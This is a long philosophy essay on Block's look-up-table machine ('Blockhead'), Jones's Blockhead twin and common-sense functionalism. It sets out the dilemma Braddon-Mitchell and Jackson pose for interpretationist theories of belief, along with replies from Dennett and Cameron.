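Suppose the judge can type only three things, "Hello", "Are you cold?" and "Why?", and the conversation lasts four turns, each with one input and one reply. There are 3 possible inputs on the first turn, 3 × 3 = 9 sequences of inputs over two turns, 27 over three and 81 over four. The programmers need a reply for each sequence, so they write 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 replies, which one person could do in an afternoon. Some of the entries might look like this.

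| Inputs so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| "Why?" | "Why what?" |
| "Are you cold?" | "A little." |
| "Are you cold?", "Why?" | "Someone left the window open." |
| "Are you cold?", "Why?", "Why?" | "To let the smoke out. I burned the toast." |
| "Are you cold?", "Why?", "Why?", "Are you cold?" | "Yes, and you've already asked me." |

The machine gives three different replies to "Why?" here because it looks up the whole conversation so far in its table, not just the latest sentence. Unlike Weizenbaum's program, it has no repetitive pattern that an expert interpreter could notice, however many conversations she tries.

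The same conversations take up more room as a list of strings than as a tree. Each of the 81 full conversations has eight sentences, so the list takes up 648 sentences on the tape. The tree needs only 240, made up of 120 inputs and a reply to each, because conversations that begin alike share a branch. The list in Block's first version is longer still, since it contains every sensible string. If the programmers found two good replies to every input, each turn could go in 3 × 2 = 6 ways, and the list would contain 6^4 = 1,296 strings.

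With *k* possible inputs at each turn, a conversation of *n* turns has *k*^*n* possible input sequences, and for real conversation *k* is enormous. Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of them also make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

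The figure is very rough. It includes conversations with irrelevant replies, which the team would throw out, and leaves out those in which the judge types gibberish, which the machine must also answer. The tree would be smaller because only the judge's half of the conversation branches. If the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences, there are (10^15)^50 = 10^750 paths, still far too many to store.

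Block raises the number as an objection to his own argument and replies that it does not matter, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He adds that the laws of nature might even allow the machine, since physics does not rule out a region where matter is infinitely divisible and the tapes would fit into something the size of a head.

Another objection is that the machine must stop when it reaches the end of its strings, while a person could carry on. Block answers that the team could prepare for a test of any given length, and that people run out too, since no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. He grants that, in an idealised sense, our capacity may be unlimited, because with endless memory and an overriding wish to pass the test we might go on for ever, whereas the machine could not. But to state the difference this way, one has to separate the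 mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and so begin to describe a person's internal workings.

### Psychologism

In his later account, Block says the tree machine has "the intelligence of a jukebox". If he is right, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. He concludes that psychologism is true, his name for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it. More exactly, psychologism holds that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do in other circumstances, even though one is fully intelligent and the other has no intelligence at all.

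Psychologism implies that at least one kind of processing, fetching a finished reply from a vast store, cannot produce intelligent behaviour, but it does not specify which kinds can. The charge of chauvinism therefore does not apply to it. Block's Martians are unlike us inside, but they work out their replies from the information they hold instead of looking them up. Block objects to the way the look-up machine works, and he would object just as much to a Martian that worked that way.

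He does not expect all intelligent behaviour to come from one kind of processing. He also doubts that unintelligent systems that behave intelligently must have anything interesting in common, because he can imagine some that simulate a person's particles or neurons instead of consulting a table.

Block is not sure, though, what he would say if scientists discovered that human beings work by look-up table. If "intelligence" refers to whatever processing humans do, he would have to admit that his machine was intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist must agree that God would then exist, but can remain an atheist. Block thinks the evidence that we do not work like his machine is overwhelming. It would be absurd to suppose that someone long ago recorded both his arguments and your replies and put the recording in your brain. Still,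 his view makes the existence of thinkers depend on how the brain works, which is the kind of dependence Cameron wants to avoid.

Dennett commented on an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. He suggested amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, the kind of growth that triples the toy table with every turn. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it places a condition on internal processing. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system need only postpone the explosion until the conversation is over, a look-up machine with some clever ways of saving memory might qualify. If it must avoid the explosion altogether, we might not qualify, because our brains may only postpone it. According to Block, Dennett told him that he accepted the amended definition. Its internal condition is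 very weak, but it still fits badly with Dennett's usual claim that the best predictive interpretation settles what a system believes.

### Borrowed chess

Critics could accuse Block of giving "intelligent" a new meaning, since we usually judge intelligence by performance and he seems to be adding a rule about what goes on inside. Block answers with a chess story that Georges Rey told him was true. A man plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. He seems to be a genius, but he is only carrying moves between two people who are really playing each other, a method he read about in a comic book. Once we learn this, we stop treating his play as evidence of intelligence, without changing the meaning of the word. Block concludes that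 our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that merely echo someone else's intelligence.

The man with the two boards is more like a two-way radio than like the look-up machine. A radio gives sensible answers only because the person at the other end hears the questions, whereas the machine's programmers never hear the judge and could all be dead before the conversation starts. Block accepts that his machine therefore has a capacity to reply that a radio lacks. An interpreter could also expose the man without studying his brain, just by sending one grandmaster home, because he would then have no idea how to move.

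The copycat in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* is harder to expose. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson first describe a player who asks experts what to do at every move, and then replace the experts with a chart the experts drew up beforehand. The chart gives Black's best reply to each legal opening move by White, then to each move White can make after that, and so on through the game. Someone with such a chart could play very good chess without being any good at chess. An observer might try to catch him by changing a rule, which would make the chart useless. If the experts added branches for every possible rule change, the already impossibly large chart would grow larger, but this test would no longer expose him.

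An expert interpreter who judges by outward facts has the same trouble with Blockhead. The programmers can include in the table whatever she would try. She needs to know what a walker would do in other situations to credit the walker with noticing a rabbit, but such knowledge does not help her with Blockhead.

Block thinks the machine's basic fault is the extreme simplicity of its processing, rather than its reliance on its programmers' intelligence. As in the chess examples, someone else does supply the intelligence. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that point in the conversation. But a look-up machine that came together by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, although it would not be repeating anyone's ideas. Block also doesn't think that every machine built by intelligent people merely borrows their intelligence. If engineers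 gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours belongs to us although our parents did much to produce it.

### Jones's twin

A machine that only types could at most be a counterexample to a theory of conversation, and interpreters also watch what their subjects do. Block therefore extends the table to a robot. This requires a finite range of possible stimulation, like the range of things that someone can type. He argues that our concept of intelligence allows a being to have senses limited in this way. Suppose that the Martians' eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would take this as a reason to deny that the Martians were intelligent. Yet there are only finitely many such pictures, and so only finitely many series of them in a given time, which programmers could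 in principle list. A coarse grid of 100 by 100 dots allows 2^10,000 possible pictures, or about 10^3010, so there are already more possibilities for a single picture than for Block's hour of typing.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson draw up the table for the whole life of a man called Jones. The top row lists every combination of light, pressure, gravity and so on that could affect the surface of his body at the first moment of his life. Below each combination, the table gives the response Jones would make to it, then every combination that could follow that response, and so on. How long Jones lives depends on what happens to him, so the table covers 150 years to be safe. The number of entries is finite because there are limits to how finely anyone can distinguish between stimuli and to how many different movements a body can make.

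Jones's Blockhead twin looks like Jones, but a chip inside it stores this table and controls everything it does. If Jones would take his umbrella on seeing dark clouds, cancel the picnic, or tell a hunter where the rabbit went, the twin would do the same. The twin's behavior matches his in every possible situation, including those that never arise.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson point out that there is a fact about how Jones would respond to each possible series of stimuli, whether or not anyone could find it out, and that the chip need only match these facts.

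Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use the twin against input-output functionalism. The twin has the same overall link between stimulation and behaviour as Jones, and its chip puts the causes of its behaviour inside it, as that theory requires. Yet they think it plain that the twin has no thoughts. They compare it to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up, and so does not fully understand what a square root is. Some defenders of interpretationism disagree and hold that the twin does think.

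If the verdict is correct, it also counts against any interpretationist whose expert can use only outward facts as evidence. Jones and his twin give her the same evidence, so if she says that Jones believes it will rain, she must say the same of the twin. The verdict would therefore refute even the weakest claim that Byrne considered, that anything an ideal interpreter would judge to be a thinker is one. Pautz and Stoljar list both Dennett's and Davidson's theories among those that Blockhead seems to refute. The principle at stake is that two subjects cannot differ mentally without differing in how they are disposed to behave. Block credits Stephen White with noticing that many philosophers who reject behaviourism, including Davidson, still hold this principle.

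Because the table begins at the first moment of Jones's life, the twin could have had the same childhood as Jones, with the same neighbours and weather. An interpreter who looked for a difference in their pasts would then find only a difference in how each came into existence.

### Why the twin does not think

Even if the twin obviously has no thoughts, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think everyone should explain why it has none. They first reject the explanation that its responses are all fixed in advance, which may seem to deprive it of the flexibility of a rational being. If determinism is true, everything we do is also fixed in advance, and that would not stop us from thinking. Adding chance events would not make an irrational process rational either, and Block's original machine is no more intelligent for picking its strings at random.

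Their own explanation depends on how thoughts cause one another. Given our other beliefs and our experience, it is irrational for us to believe that the Earth is flat, but someone with a different history might reasonably believe it. Rationality therefore depends partly on whether beliefs develop in the right way from earlier beliefs and experience. Suppose a brain scientist uses a probe in your brain to cause the thought that lets you announce a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers. What you say is brilliant, but it is not a sign of your intelligence, because the thought did not grow out of your earlier ones. A belief's effects matter too. A state is the belief that the cricket will stop if it rains partly because, together with the belief that it is raining, it tends to produce the belief that the cricket will stop.

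Blockhead's states do not produce one another in this way. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson call each set of possible inputs, together with the stored responses to them, a node. At any time one node is active, meaning the machine will search it when the next input arrives. That input determines both the response and which node becomes active next. So the past affects Blockhead only by selecting a node, whose contents were fixed when the table was made.

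For example, suppose someone replaces the reply "A little" in the toy table with "No, I'm too hot". If the judge asks "Are you cold?" and then "Why?", the machine's replies will be that it is too hot and then that someone left the window open. The second reply stays the same because the first played no part in producing it. A person who had felt too hot would have given a different reason.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson make a similar comparison with a sundial. If you make a sundial on Monday, it will work on Tuesday without further effort, because its state on Monday is a large part of what causes its state on Tuesday. But someone who makes a Blockhead has to write Tuesday's responses separately. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also compare the table to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending you to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe leads you to the sauce recipe but does not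 affect what the sauce recipe contains.

A defender of Blockhead could reply that its past affects its behaviour at least as thoroughly as ours affects our own. After three turns of the toy conversation, the node the machine has reached records all three inputs exactly, and its next reply depends on each of them. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson can accept that Blockhead's behaviour depends on its history in this way. Their objection is that what it would say later does not depend on the content of its earlier states. In the toy example, that dependence existed in the programmer, who wrote the reply about the window because the character had just said that she was a little cold.

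This explanation has an advantage over the idea that Blockhead merely borrows its intelligence, because it also applies to a table that came about by accident, where there was nobody to borrow from. It also commits Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson to more than Block's psychologism, because they state a positive requirement for what must happen inside a thinker. Block's Martians would meet this requirement, since their later conclusions come from their earlier ones. Cameron's imagined Analogoids, who have no inner regularity that matches their behaviour, might not meet it, and anyone who accepts the requirement must be willing to say that they never had a thought.

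### The Martian marionette

An example in Christopher Peacocke's 1983 book *Sense and Content* shows that it helps little to require only that the causes of behaviour be internal. As Cameron recounts it, Peacocke imagines a human body, "The Body", that is normal except that it has no brain. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars. The computer's Martian builders have given it information about the Body's history and a huge stock of conditional statements of what a typical human with a given history would do in response to a given stimulus. The computer uses these to move the Body, which behaves just as a person would. Cameron doubts that there is a typical human response to most things, so she has the Martians invent a particular character instead, much as Block's programmers do with his aunt.

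Peacocke thinks that the Body is only a marionette, with no beliefs or desires. An input-output functionalist can agree, for the same reason that she denies a mind to Jane, a woman controlled by distant puppeteers. She requires the main causes of a thing's movements to be inside it, and the main causes of the Body's movements are on Mars. Jones's twin meets this requirement because its table is in its own head and no one is sending it instructions.

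But the requirement concerns only where the causes are. If the Martians made their computer small enough to fit into the Body's empty skull, the Body would satisfy the requirement, even though the computer would work exactly as before. Peacocke's own diagnosis is that the Body and the computer, even taken together, have no states related to one another as we ordinarily take beliefs, experiences, memories and intentions to be. If he is right, moving the computer would make no difference, and the marionette and Blockhead have much the same defect.

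Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson cannot treat distance as decisive either. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism* they discuss a robot that walks into Kowloon while a man in Dallas works out its every move by following an elaborate book of instructions, with radio carrying the signals between them. They hold that the robot, the radio, the book and parts of the man's brain together make up a thinker, whom they call Lin. On this view the causes of Lin's behaviour are inside her, since all these things are parts of her. A defender of the marionette could likewise draw its boundary around both the Body and the computer on Mars, and the requirement would then no longer exclude the marionette.

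An expert who knows what her subject would do in every situation knows that the Body would collapse in a room that blocked radio signals, so she might discover the radio link without opening anything up. She would still have to decide whether whatever was at the other end was thinking. Jones's twin has no such link and would behave as Jones would in any room.

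## Common-sense functionalism and the dilemma in full

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that Jones's twin does not think, because its later states do not develop from its earlier ones. They believe everyone knows, at least implicitly, that thoughts have to develop in this way. Common-sense functionalists build their whole theory of mind from such knowledge.

### Lewis's murder mystery

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) sets out the standard way of turning common knowledge into definitions, which adapts a technique of the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Lewis introduces it with a story in which a detective tells the people gathered in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic on Tuesday night, X gave Z the lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have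 never heard these three names before, and the detective never explains them, but they understand the names because they know what X, Y and Z are supposed to have done. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

The detective could have left out the names and said that there are three people such that the first was Body's partner in Uganda, the second set a bomb in the attic, and so on. This version is the story's Ramsey sentence, formed by replacing the new names with variables and asserting that something fits them. Lewis thinks it would explain the murder just as well.

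If two different trios fitted the story, "X" would name nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. A small mistake in the story matters less. If Y really went to the attic at 11:37 and the detective said 11:17, the names still refer to the trio that fits the story best, provided it fits closely enough.

Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind. We collect all the platitudes we can think of about how mental states, stimuli and bodily responses cause one another. A typical one is that someone in certain mental states who receives a certain stimulus will tend to go into other states and move in certain ways. Lewis admits only platitudes that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows, because he wants them to give the meanings of words, and those meanings are common knowledge too. To allow for a few errors, he requires only that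 most of the platitudes be true. If there were just three, P, Q and R, his theory would be "P and Q, or P and R, or Q and R".

Lewis takes from Wilfrid Sellars the myth that a prehistoric genius invented the words "belief" and "desire" to explain people's behaviour. He doesn't believe this happened, but thinks it may be a good myth, meaning that our words mean what they would have meant if it were true. His evidence is that the platitudes sound true by definition, which would also explain why so many philosophers found behaviourism plausible.

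### Defining Jones's belief about the rain

A toy theory with five platitudes is enough to show how the method works.

1. Dark clouds in front of a person's open eyes tend to cause the belief that it will rain.
2. Hours spent in wet clothes tend to cause the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry together tend to cause movements that end with an umbrella over the person's head.
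4. The belief that it will rain tends to cause the belief that there will be no cricket.
5. The belief that there will be no cricket tends to keep the person away from the cricket ground.

The theory names three mental states: the belief about rain, the desire to stay dry and the belief about cricket. If we replace them with the variables *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, we get the Ramsey sentence. It says that there are three states such that dark clouds in front of open eyes tend to cause *x*₁, hours in wet clothes tend to cause *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₂ together tend to cause the umbrella movements, *x*₁ tends to cause *x*₃, and *x*₃ tends to keep the person away from the cricket ground. Let T(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) stand for all of that. Following the pattern that Block gives for pain, we can then define the belief:

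*y* believes that it will rain if and only if ∃*x*₁∃*x*₂∃*x*₃ [T(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) and *y* is in *x*₁].

In words, Jones believes that it will rain if he has three states connected in these ways and is now in the first of them. To define the desire to stay dry, we change only the end of the formula, so that *y* is in *x*₂.

The platitudes are clumsily worded because no mental terms may remain once variables replace the names of mental states. "Sees dark clouds" is unsuitable because seeing is mental, and "takes an umbrella" because it suggests that the person means to take it. The course notes *Common-Sense Functionalism* suggest describing behaviour by its usual effect on the person's surroundings. Hailing a taxi, for example, is whatever behaviour tends to end with you in a taxi, so a Martian could do it with a tentacle.

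This method avoids a difficulty that the behaviourists could not solve: they could not describe the behaviour that goes with one desire without mentioning other beliefs and desires. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Gene believes that it is going to rain but takes no umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. In the toy theory, Gene is in *x*₁ but not in *x*₂, so he leaves his umbrella behind, but the clouds still caused his belief, and the belief still keeps him away from the cricket.

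*Common-Sense Functionalism* uses the example of a Coke machine to answer the worry that defining each state by its relations to the others is circular. The machine sells Coke for a dollar and accepts dollar and fifty-cent coins. It is in one state when nobody has paid anything and in another when it has received fifty cents towards a Coke. A fifty-cent coin moves it from the first state to the second, and another makes it release a Coke and return to the first. We cannot fully describe either state without mentioning the other. But an engineer with the whole description could open the machine and find out which arrangement of levers was which state, so the definitions are informative.

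A theory can still contain too little to tell its states apart. If we kept only the platitude about umbrellas, *x*₁ and *x*₂ would be interchangeable, and we could not say which was the belief and which the desire. The platitudes about clouds and wet clothes prevent this. But even all five are far from describing a mind, since an engineer could satisfy them with a camera, a damp sensor, a motorised umbrella and a brake that stops the device from entering cricket grounds. Block worries that even the full theory might be too easy to satisfy, because the economy of Bolivia might have states connected in the right ways.

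Common-sense functionalists reply that people know far more about the mind than they can easily put into words. *Common-Sense Functionalism* concedes that few platitudes may be common knowledge in Lewis's demanding sense, and appeals instead to implicit knowledge like our knowledge of grammar. Most people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules. Similarly, we predict what others will do so reliably that we probably have an implicit theory of how their minds work. In a review of Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's textbook *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition*, Whiting quotes them as crediting ordinary people with "an implicit mastery of a detailed and complex scheme" that links stimuli, behaviour and mental states.

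Whiting complains that the book ignores a rival explanation of this success. According to Alvin Goldman, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, we predict what Jones will do by imagining ourselves in his situation and seeing what we would believe, perhaps by running our own belief-forming processes "off-line". If they are right, someone could predict Jones well just by having a mind like his, and our skill at prediction would be much weaker evidence that we share an implicit theory. Common-sense functionalists would then have to find the defining roles another way, such as by asking people what they would say about imaginary cases.

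### The role and the state that fills it

Something in Jones's brain presumably fills the role of *x*₁. If neuroscientists discovered that it was a certain pattern of activity, N, they would be in the same position as the detective's listeners when they learned about Plum. Lewis sets out the inference in three lines:

- The belief that it will rain is whatever fills a certain causal role, by definition.
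- N fills that role, according to neuroscience.
- Therefore the belief that it will rain is N.

Lewis allows that different states may fill the role in different creatures. In a Martian, the pressure in some tube might fill it. Functionalists disagree about what the belief is in that case. Realiser functionalists, such as Lewis, identify the belief with the state that fills the role, so Jones's belief is N and the Martian's is a pressure. Role functionalists identify it with the property of having some state that fills the role, so Jones and the Martian are in the same mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an advantage of each view. Role functionalists can more easily say that minds made of different materials share their thoughts, whereas realiser functionalists can more easily explain how a belief moves an arm, since N is the kind of thing that makes muscles contract.

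But they agree about who has the belief, because both require something to fill the role. The charge of collapse concerns only who has which beliefs, so it doesn't matter which kind of functionalism interpretationism is said to collapse into.

Both kinds also make the existence of beliefs depend on internal facts. Lewis says that either all mental terms refer or none do. If nothing inside Jones came close to fitting everyday psychology, he would have no mental states, however normally he behaved. Common-sense functionalists therefore answer yes to Cameron's question about internal organisation.

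### Three ways of choosing the roles

Input-output functionalists keep only part of the toy theory. They require that dark clouds and a history of wet clothes lead to umbrellas and empty seats at the cricket, and that the causes be mostly inside the person. They don't require a state caused by the clouds to cause another state about cricket.

Scientific functionalists do care about the connections between inner states, but they leave it to psychologists to discover which ones matter. The course notes *Empirical Functionalisms* explain the usual version by analogy with water. People pick out water as the clear, colourless liquid around them, but chemists had to discover that being H₂O is what makes something water. Similarly, everyday platitudes help us pick out the states we call beliefs, and psychologists then discover what role makes them beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Jerry Fodor's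 example of a psychologist who explains forgetting by supposing that memory traces decay, and that stress or emotion affects the decay in certain ways. A neural process counts as the decay of a memory trace if it does what the psychologist's theory requires.

This approach has clear attractions. Psychologists may be able to distinguish depression from listlessness by causes and effects that ordinary people have never noticed, and scientific functionalists can drop a supposed condition such as hysteria if there is no evidence for it. But if the best psychological theory differs greatly from what we ordinarily believe about thoughts, its defenders may be describing something other than thoughts.

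They also risk chauvinism. If the theory describes in detail how humans process information, a creature that reaches the same results in a different way won't fit it. *Empirical Functionalisms* compares word processors that do the same job on a Mac and on a Windows machine. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson add that, on such a theory, some beings might lack minds because their internal processors were better than ours. Block's Martians, whose psychology differs from ours throughout, might also count as mindless.

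Scientific functionalists can try to avoid chauvinism by making their descriptions more abstract, but they can go too far. If we replace the coins and the Coke in the description of the vending machine with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, it could also fit a ticket seller. A similarly abstract description of pain could fit a computer that only did arithmetic and had no connection with bodily damage. A more moderate option is to require a similarity to human processing that is loose enough to include every mind that common sense would recognise. According to *Empirical Functionalisms*, this version collapses into common-sense functionalism, so interpretationists are not the only ones who face that charge.

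| | Input-output functionalism | Common-sense functionalism | Scientific functionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must inner states cause one another in particular ways? | No | Yes, in ways we all implicitly know | Yes, in ways psychologists discover |
| Do Block's Martians think? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Does Jones's twin think? | Yes | No, according to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson | No, if psychologists find that human beings do not work by look-up table |

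### Why Blockhead does not refute common-sense functionalism

If Jones's twin has no thoughts, input-output functionalism is false, because the twin meets all its requirements for having thoughts. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson give two reasons why common-sense functionalism survives this objection.

The main point is that the twin fails a requirement that common-sense functionalists already make. Ordinary people know, even if they have never put it into words, that what someone believes now depends on what he believed before and on what has happened to him since. The fourth platitude of the toy theory is an example. When Jones sees the clouds, he comes to believe that it will rain, and this belief causes him to believe that there will be no cricket. The twin also stays away from the ground, but only because that response was already in its table, under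 the entry that the clouds activated. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson conclude that nothing in the twin plays the part of a belief that leads to another belief.

They also argue that common-sense functionalists could have known all along that Blockhead was no threat. People judge that the twin has no thoughts once they hear how it works, without any experiment, and common-sense functionalism is the kind of functionalism most concerned to respect such clear judgments.

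This second argument is too quick by itself. It shows that people's everyday judgments go against the twin, but not that its causal organisation is the reason. People might instead think that the programmers did all the work. The argument would also make common-sense functionalism suspiciously hard to refute, since its defenders could meet any counterexample by adding a new platitude to exclude it.

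Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson do not defend their theory that way, as their response to another of Block's examples shows. Block imagines the population of China imitating a brain. Each citizen acts as one neuron, telephoning certain numbers when certain others have rung, and a radio link connects the system to a robot that behaves like a person. Many people judge that this system has no mind. A common-sense functionalist cannot agree, because the citizens reproduce every causal connection in a human brain. So Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reject the judgment instead of adding a platitude that would exclude the system. They suggest that we fail to see a mind there because the system is too big and spread out for us to take in as one thing. A philosopher the size of a microbe, moving through a human brain, would see only simple signals and might make the same mistake about us.

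Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson trust the judgment about Blockhead because they can say which causal connections it lacks, so their case depends on everyday psychology requiring those connections. *Empirical Functionalisms* leaves some doubt about this. According to a chart in those notes, common-sense functionalists accept whatever inner states fill the everyday roles, provided the states don't fill them by a fluke, are not under outside control and do not belong to a Blockhead. If the roles already excluded Blockhead, nobody would need to exclude it separately. And if common-sense functionalists may add a ban on look-up tables, interpretationists may add one too, without becoming functionalists. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson need the ban to follow from the roles themselves, as it does if a state counts as a belief partly because of the further beliefs it tends to cause.

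### The dilemma as numbered premises

The dilemma comes from "Instrumentalism and Interpretationism", the ninth chapter of Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's *The Philosophy of Mind and Cognition* (1996). In the second edition (2007), the seventh chapter is "Four Challenges to Functionalism". The full argument runs as follows.

1. The expert interpreter judges either from outward facts alone or from outward and internal facts together.
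2. If she judges from outward facts alone, she gives the same verdict on Jones and on his Blockhead twin.
3. The twin has no beliefs.
4. If she also uses internal facts, she rejects the twin because it fails an internal condition.
5. That condition concerns the causal organisation of a thinker's states, and it is implicit in common sense.
6. Once the outward facts and the internal condition are fixed, the expert's verdict adds nothing to what makes someone a believer.

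Conclusion: interpretationism is either false or a form of common-sense functionalism.

If the expert works from outward facts alone, as Davidson's and Dennett's interpreters do, she must credit the twin with Jones's belief about the rain. Since the twin has no beliefs, this refutes interpretationism in the form Byrne tested.

Suppose instead that she may look inside. She can then judge both correctly, because she finds Jones's thoughts producing one another and finds only a table in the twin. But common-sense functionalists already say that thoughts must produce one another, and they can distinguish Jones from his twin in the same way without mentioning an expert. If her verdict adds nothing to this, the interpretationist is a common-sense functionalist.

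### How much of the argument is Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's

The course notes *Instrumentalism and Interpretationism*, which share the chapter's title, summarise the argument briefly. They explicitly state the premises that experts would ascribe the same states to you and to your Blockhead, and that they would be wrong at least about Blockhead. The notes then suggest that interpretationists could let their experts consider what happens inside the subject. This implies that an expert can choose between two kinds of evidence (premise 1) and that looking inside would lead her to deny that your Blockhead has those states (premise 4), since otherwise there would be no point in looking.

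Premise 5 comes from the discussion of Blockhead in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, where Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue that the condition the twin fails is part of our ordinary conception of belief. Premise 6 is in neither place, but the argument needs it because an interpretationist could accept that thinkers must have a certain causal organisation and still hold that the expert's verdict helps settle what those thinkers think.

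The conclusion is also firmer here than in the notes. According to the notes, an interpretationist who lets the expert look inside will change the view into "some other kind of theory of Mind", and this will "probably" be common-sense functionalism. The "probably" qualifies only which theory results, not whether the view will change.

The hedge is sensible, because interpretationists who let the expert look inside could end up with a view other than common-sense functionalism. If the expert only checks that the subject doesn't use a look-up table, their view is something like Block's psychologism, which rules out one kind of processing without specifying what a thinker needs. If she compares the subject's processing with what psychologists have found in human beings, their view is closer to scientific functionalism. The best reason to expect common-sense functionalism is that once the expert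 knows how the twin works, she can reject it without psychological research, using only what everyone already understands about belief.

Another reason given in the notes is that the principles an interpreter relies on should also count as part of common-sense functionalism. An expert who does not look inside Jones uses one of these principles when she expects him to give up on the cricket once he sees rain. A common-sense functionalist treats the same principle as the causal claim that the belief that rain stops cricket and the belief that it is raining tend to produce a third belief. If the expert looks inside Jones to check whether one state did produce the other, she is using the principle just as the functionalist does.

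Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson would not see this outcome as a disaster. Whiting reports that they prefer a form of functionalism to its rivals, and Boudewijnse (2007), another reviewer, identifies it as common-sense functionalism. They would therefore think that an interpretationist who lets the expert look inside will probably arrive at the right theory and find that it does not need the expert.

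Everything then depends on premise 6. A simple argument for it is that if two people are alike in all outward facts and in which of their inner states cause which, a perfect expert with this evidence must say the same about both. But this shows only that those facts fix her verdict. An interpretationist can agree and add that countless different causal patterns could amount to believing that it will rain, and that they have nothing in common except that an expert would interpret them that way. To answer this, a functionalist has to say what the patterns have in common without mentioning the expert. That should be possible if someone could in principle write down all the rules of rational thought. Interpretationists doubt that anyone could, and Whiting notes that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue against them in their discussion of interpretationism.

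## Keeping the expert outside

Davidson's and Dennett's interpreters judge from outward facts alone. To defend them against the dilemma, an interpretationist has to show that Jones's Blockhead twin has beliefs, show that an expert who never looks inside could tell the twin from Jones, or refuse to consider the twin on the grounds that it could not exist.

### Accepting that the twin thinks

The most direct reply is that the expert is right and Jones's twin really does believe that it will rain. Cameron takes this view, as does Dennett (2007) in *Intentional Systems Theory*, although it is hard to reconcile with the definition of intelligence he once told Block he accepted, which requires avoiding an explosion of search. Many people find the view incredible, so its defenders have to explain where the contrary intuition comes from and why we should not trust it.

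Dennett asks us to suppose that Oscar Wilde lay awake at night inventing and memorising witty answers to things people were likely to say. We would still count Wilde as an intelligent thinker. Dennett concludes that the look-up machine is similar and merely "does its thinking at a strange time".

Cameron accepts Dennett's conclusion but not this argument, because Wilde thought up his own lines, whereas other people thought up Blockhead's. If the thinking took place when the programmers wrote the table, the thoughts should be theirs, but they never had the thoughts that Blockhead expresses. When it admires a sunrise, for example, it is responding to one that no programmer saw. Treating the programmers and the machine as one thinker doesn't help either. Wilde would remember his sleepless night, but Blockhead may sincerely tell us that it has just had a new idea, and may know nothing about any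 programmers. Cameron sees no more reason to combine them than to combine a hypnotist with the person he has planted an idea in.

She prefers an explanation that William Child gave in 1994. We all know what it is to use a look-up table, as when a tourist finds a sentence in a phrasebook and reads it aloud with no idea what it means. If we imagine Blockhead doing this all day, it seems to understand nothing. But nobody in Blockhead is consulting a table. Child calls the search a sub-personal process, one that goes on inside a thinker but isn't something the thinker does, like the firing of nerve cells when we remember a name. He thinks the look-up table structure of this process is irrelevant to whether Blockhead has beliefs.

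According to Cameron, people who picture Blockhead consulting its table make one of two mistakes. They may imagine that it is aware of the table but has no mind, which is incoherent. Or they may assume that if it had a mind, it would have to be aware of its own searching, which is unjustified because we are unaware of most of what our brains do. She also denies that the stored conversations are Blockhead's memories. It could not list them if it wanted to, and it does not already believe everything it would say in some situation or other. Its replies would seem to it to arrive as ours do, sometimes after a train of thought and sometimes out of nowhere.

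Cameron suspects that Block makes the same mistake, because of what Block says about another robot. It contains a computer with a full description of your psychology, from which the computer deduces what you would do. To persuade us that the robot doesn't think, Block replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing how your mind works. If someone asks who your favourite philosopher is, you think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". When the robot is asked the same question, the tiny person works out from a description of the question's sound that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and gets the robot to make it, without understanding either the question or the answer. Cameron replies that we were interpreting the robot, not the tiny person, who is part of its machinery and need not understand what it understands.

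This is a good reply to the story about the tiny person, but Block has another argument. In a note he warns that intuitions about little people inside heads are too easy to manipulate. He says that some systems run by such people would be intelligent, and that the one in the story is not because its states do not cause one another as our mental states do. He says the look-up machine is not intelligent because its processing is extremely simple. Cameron acknowledges that Block himself separates his argument from Searle's, which depends on what the person inside understands. Her diagnosis may therefore explain why many readers dismiss Blockhead but leave Block's own reason for dismissing it unanswered.

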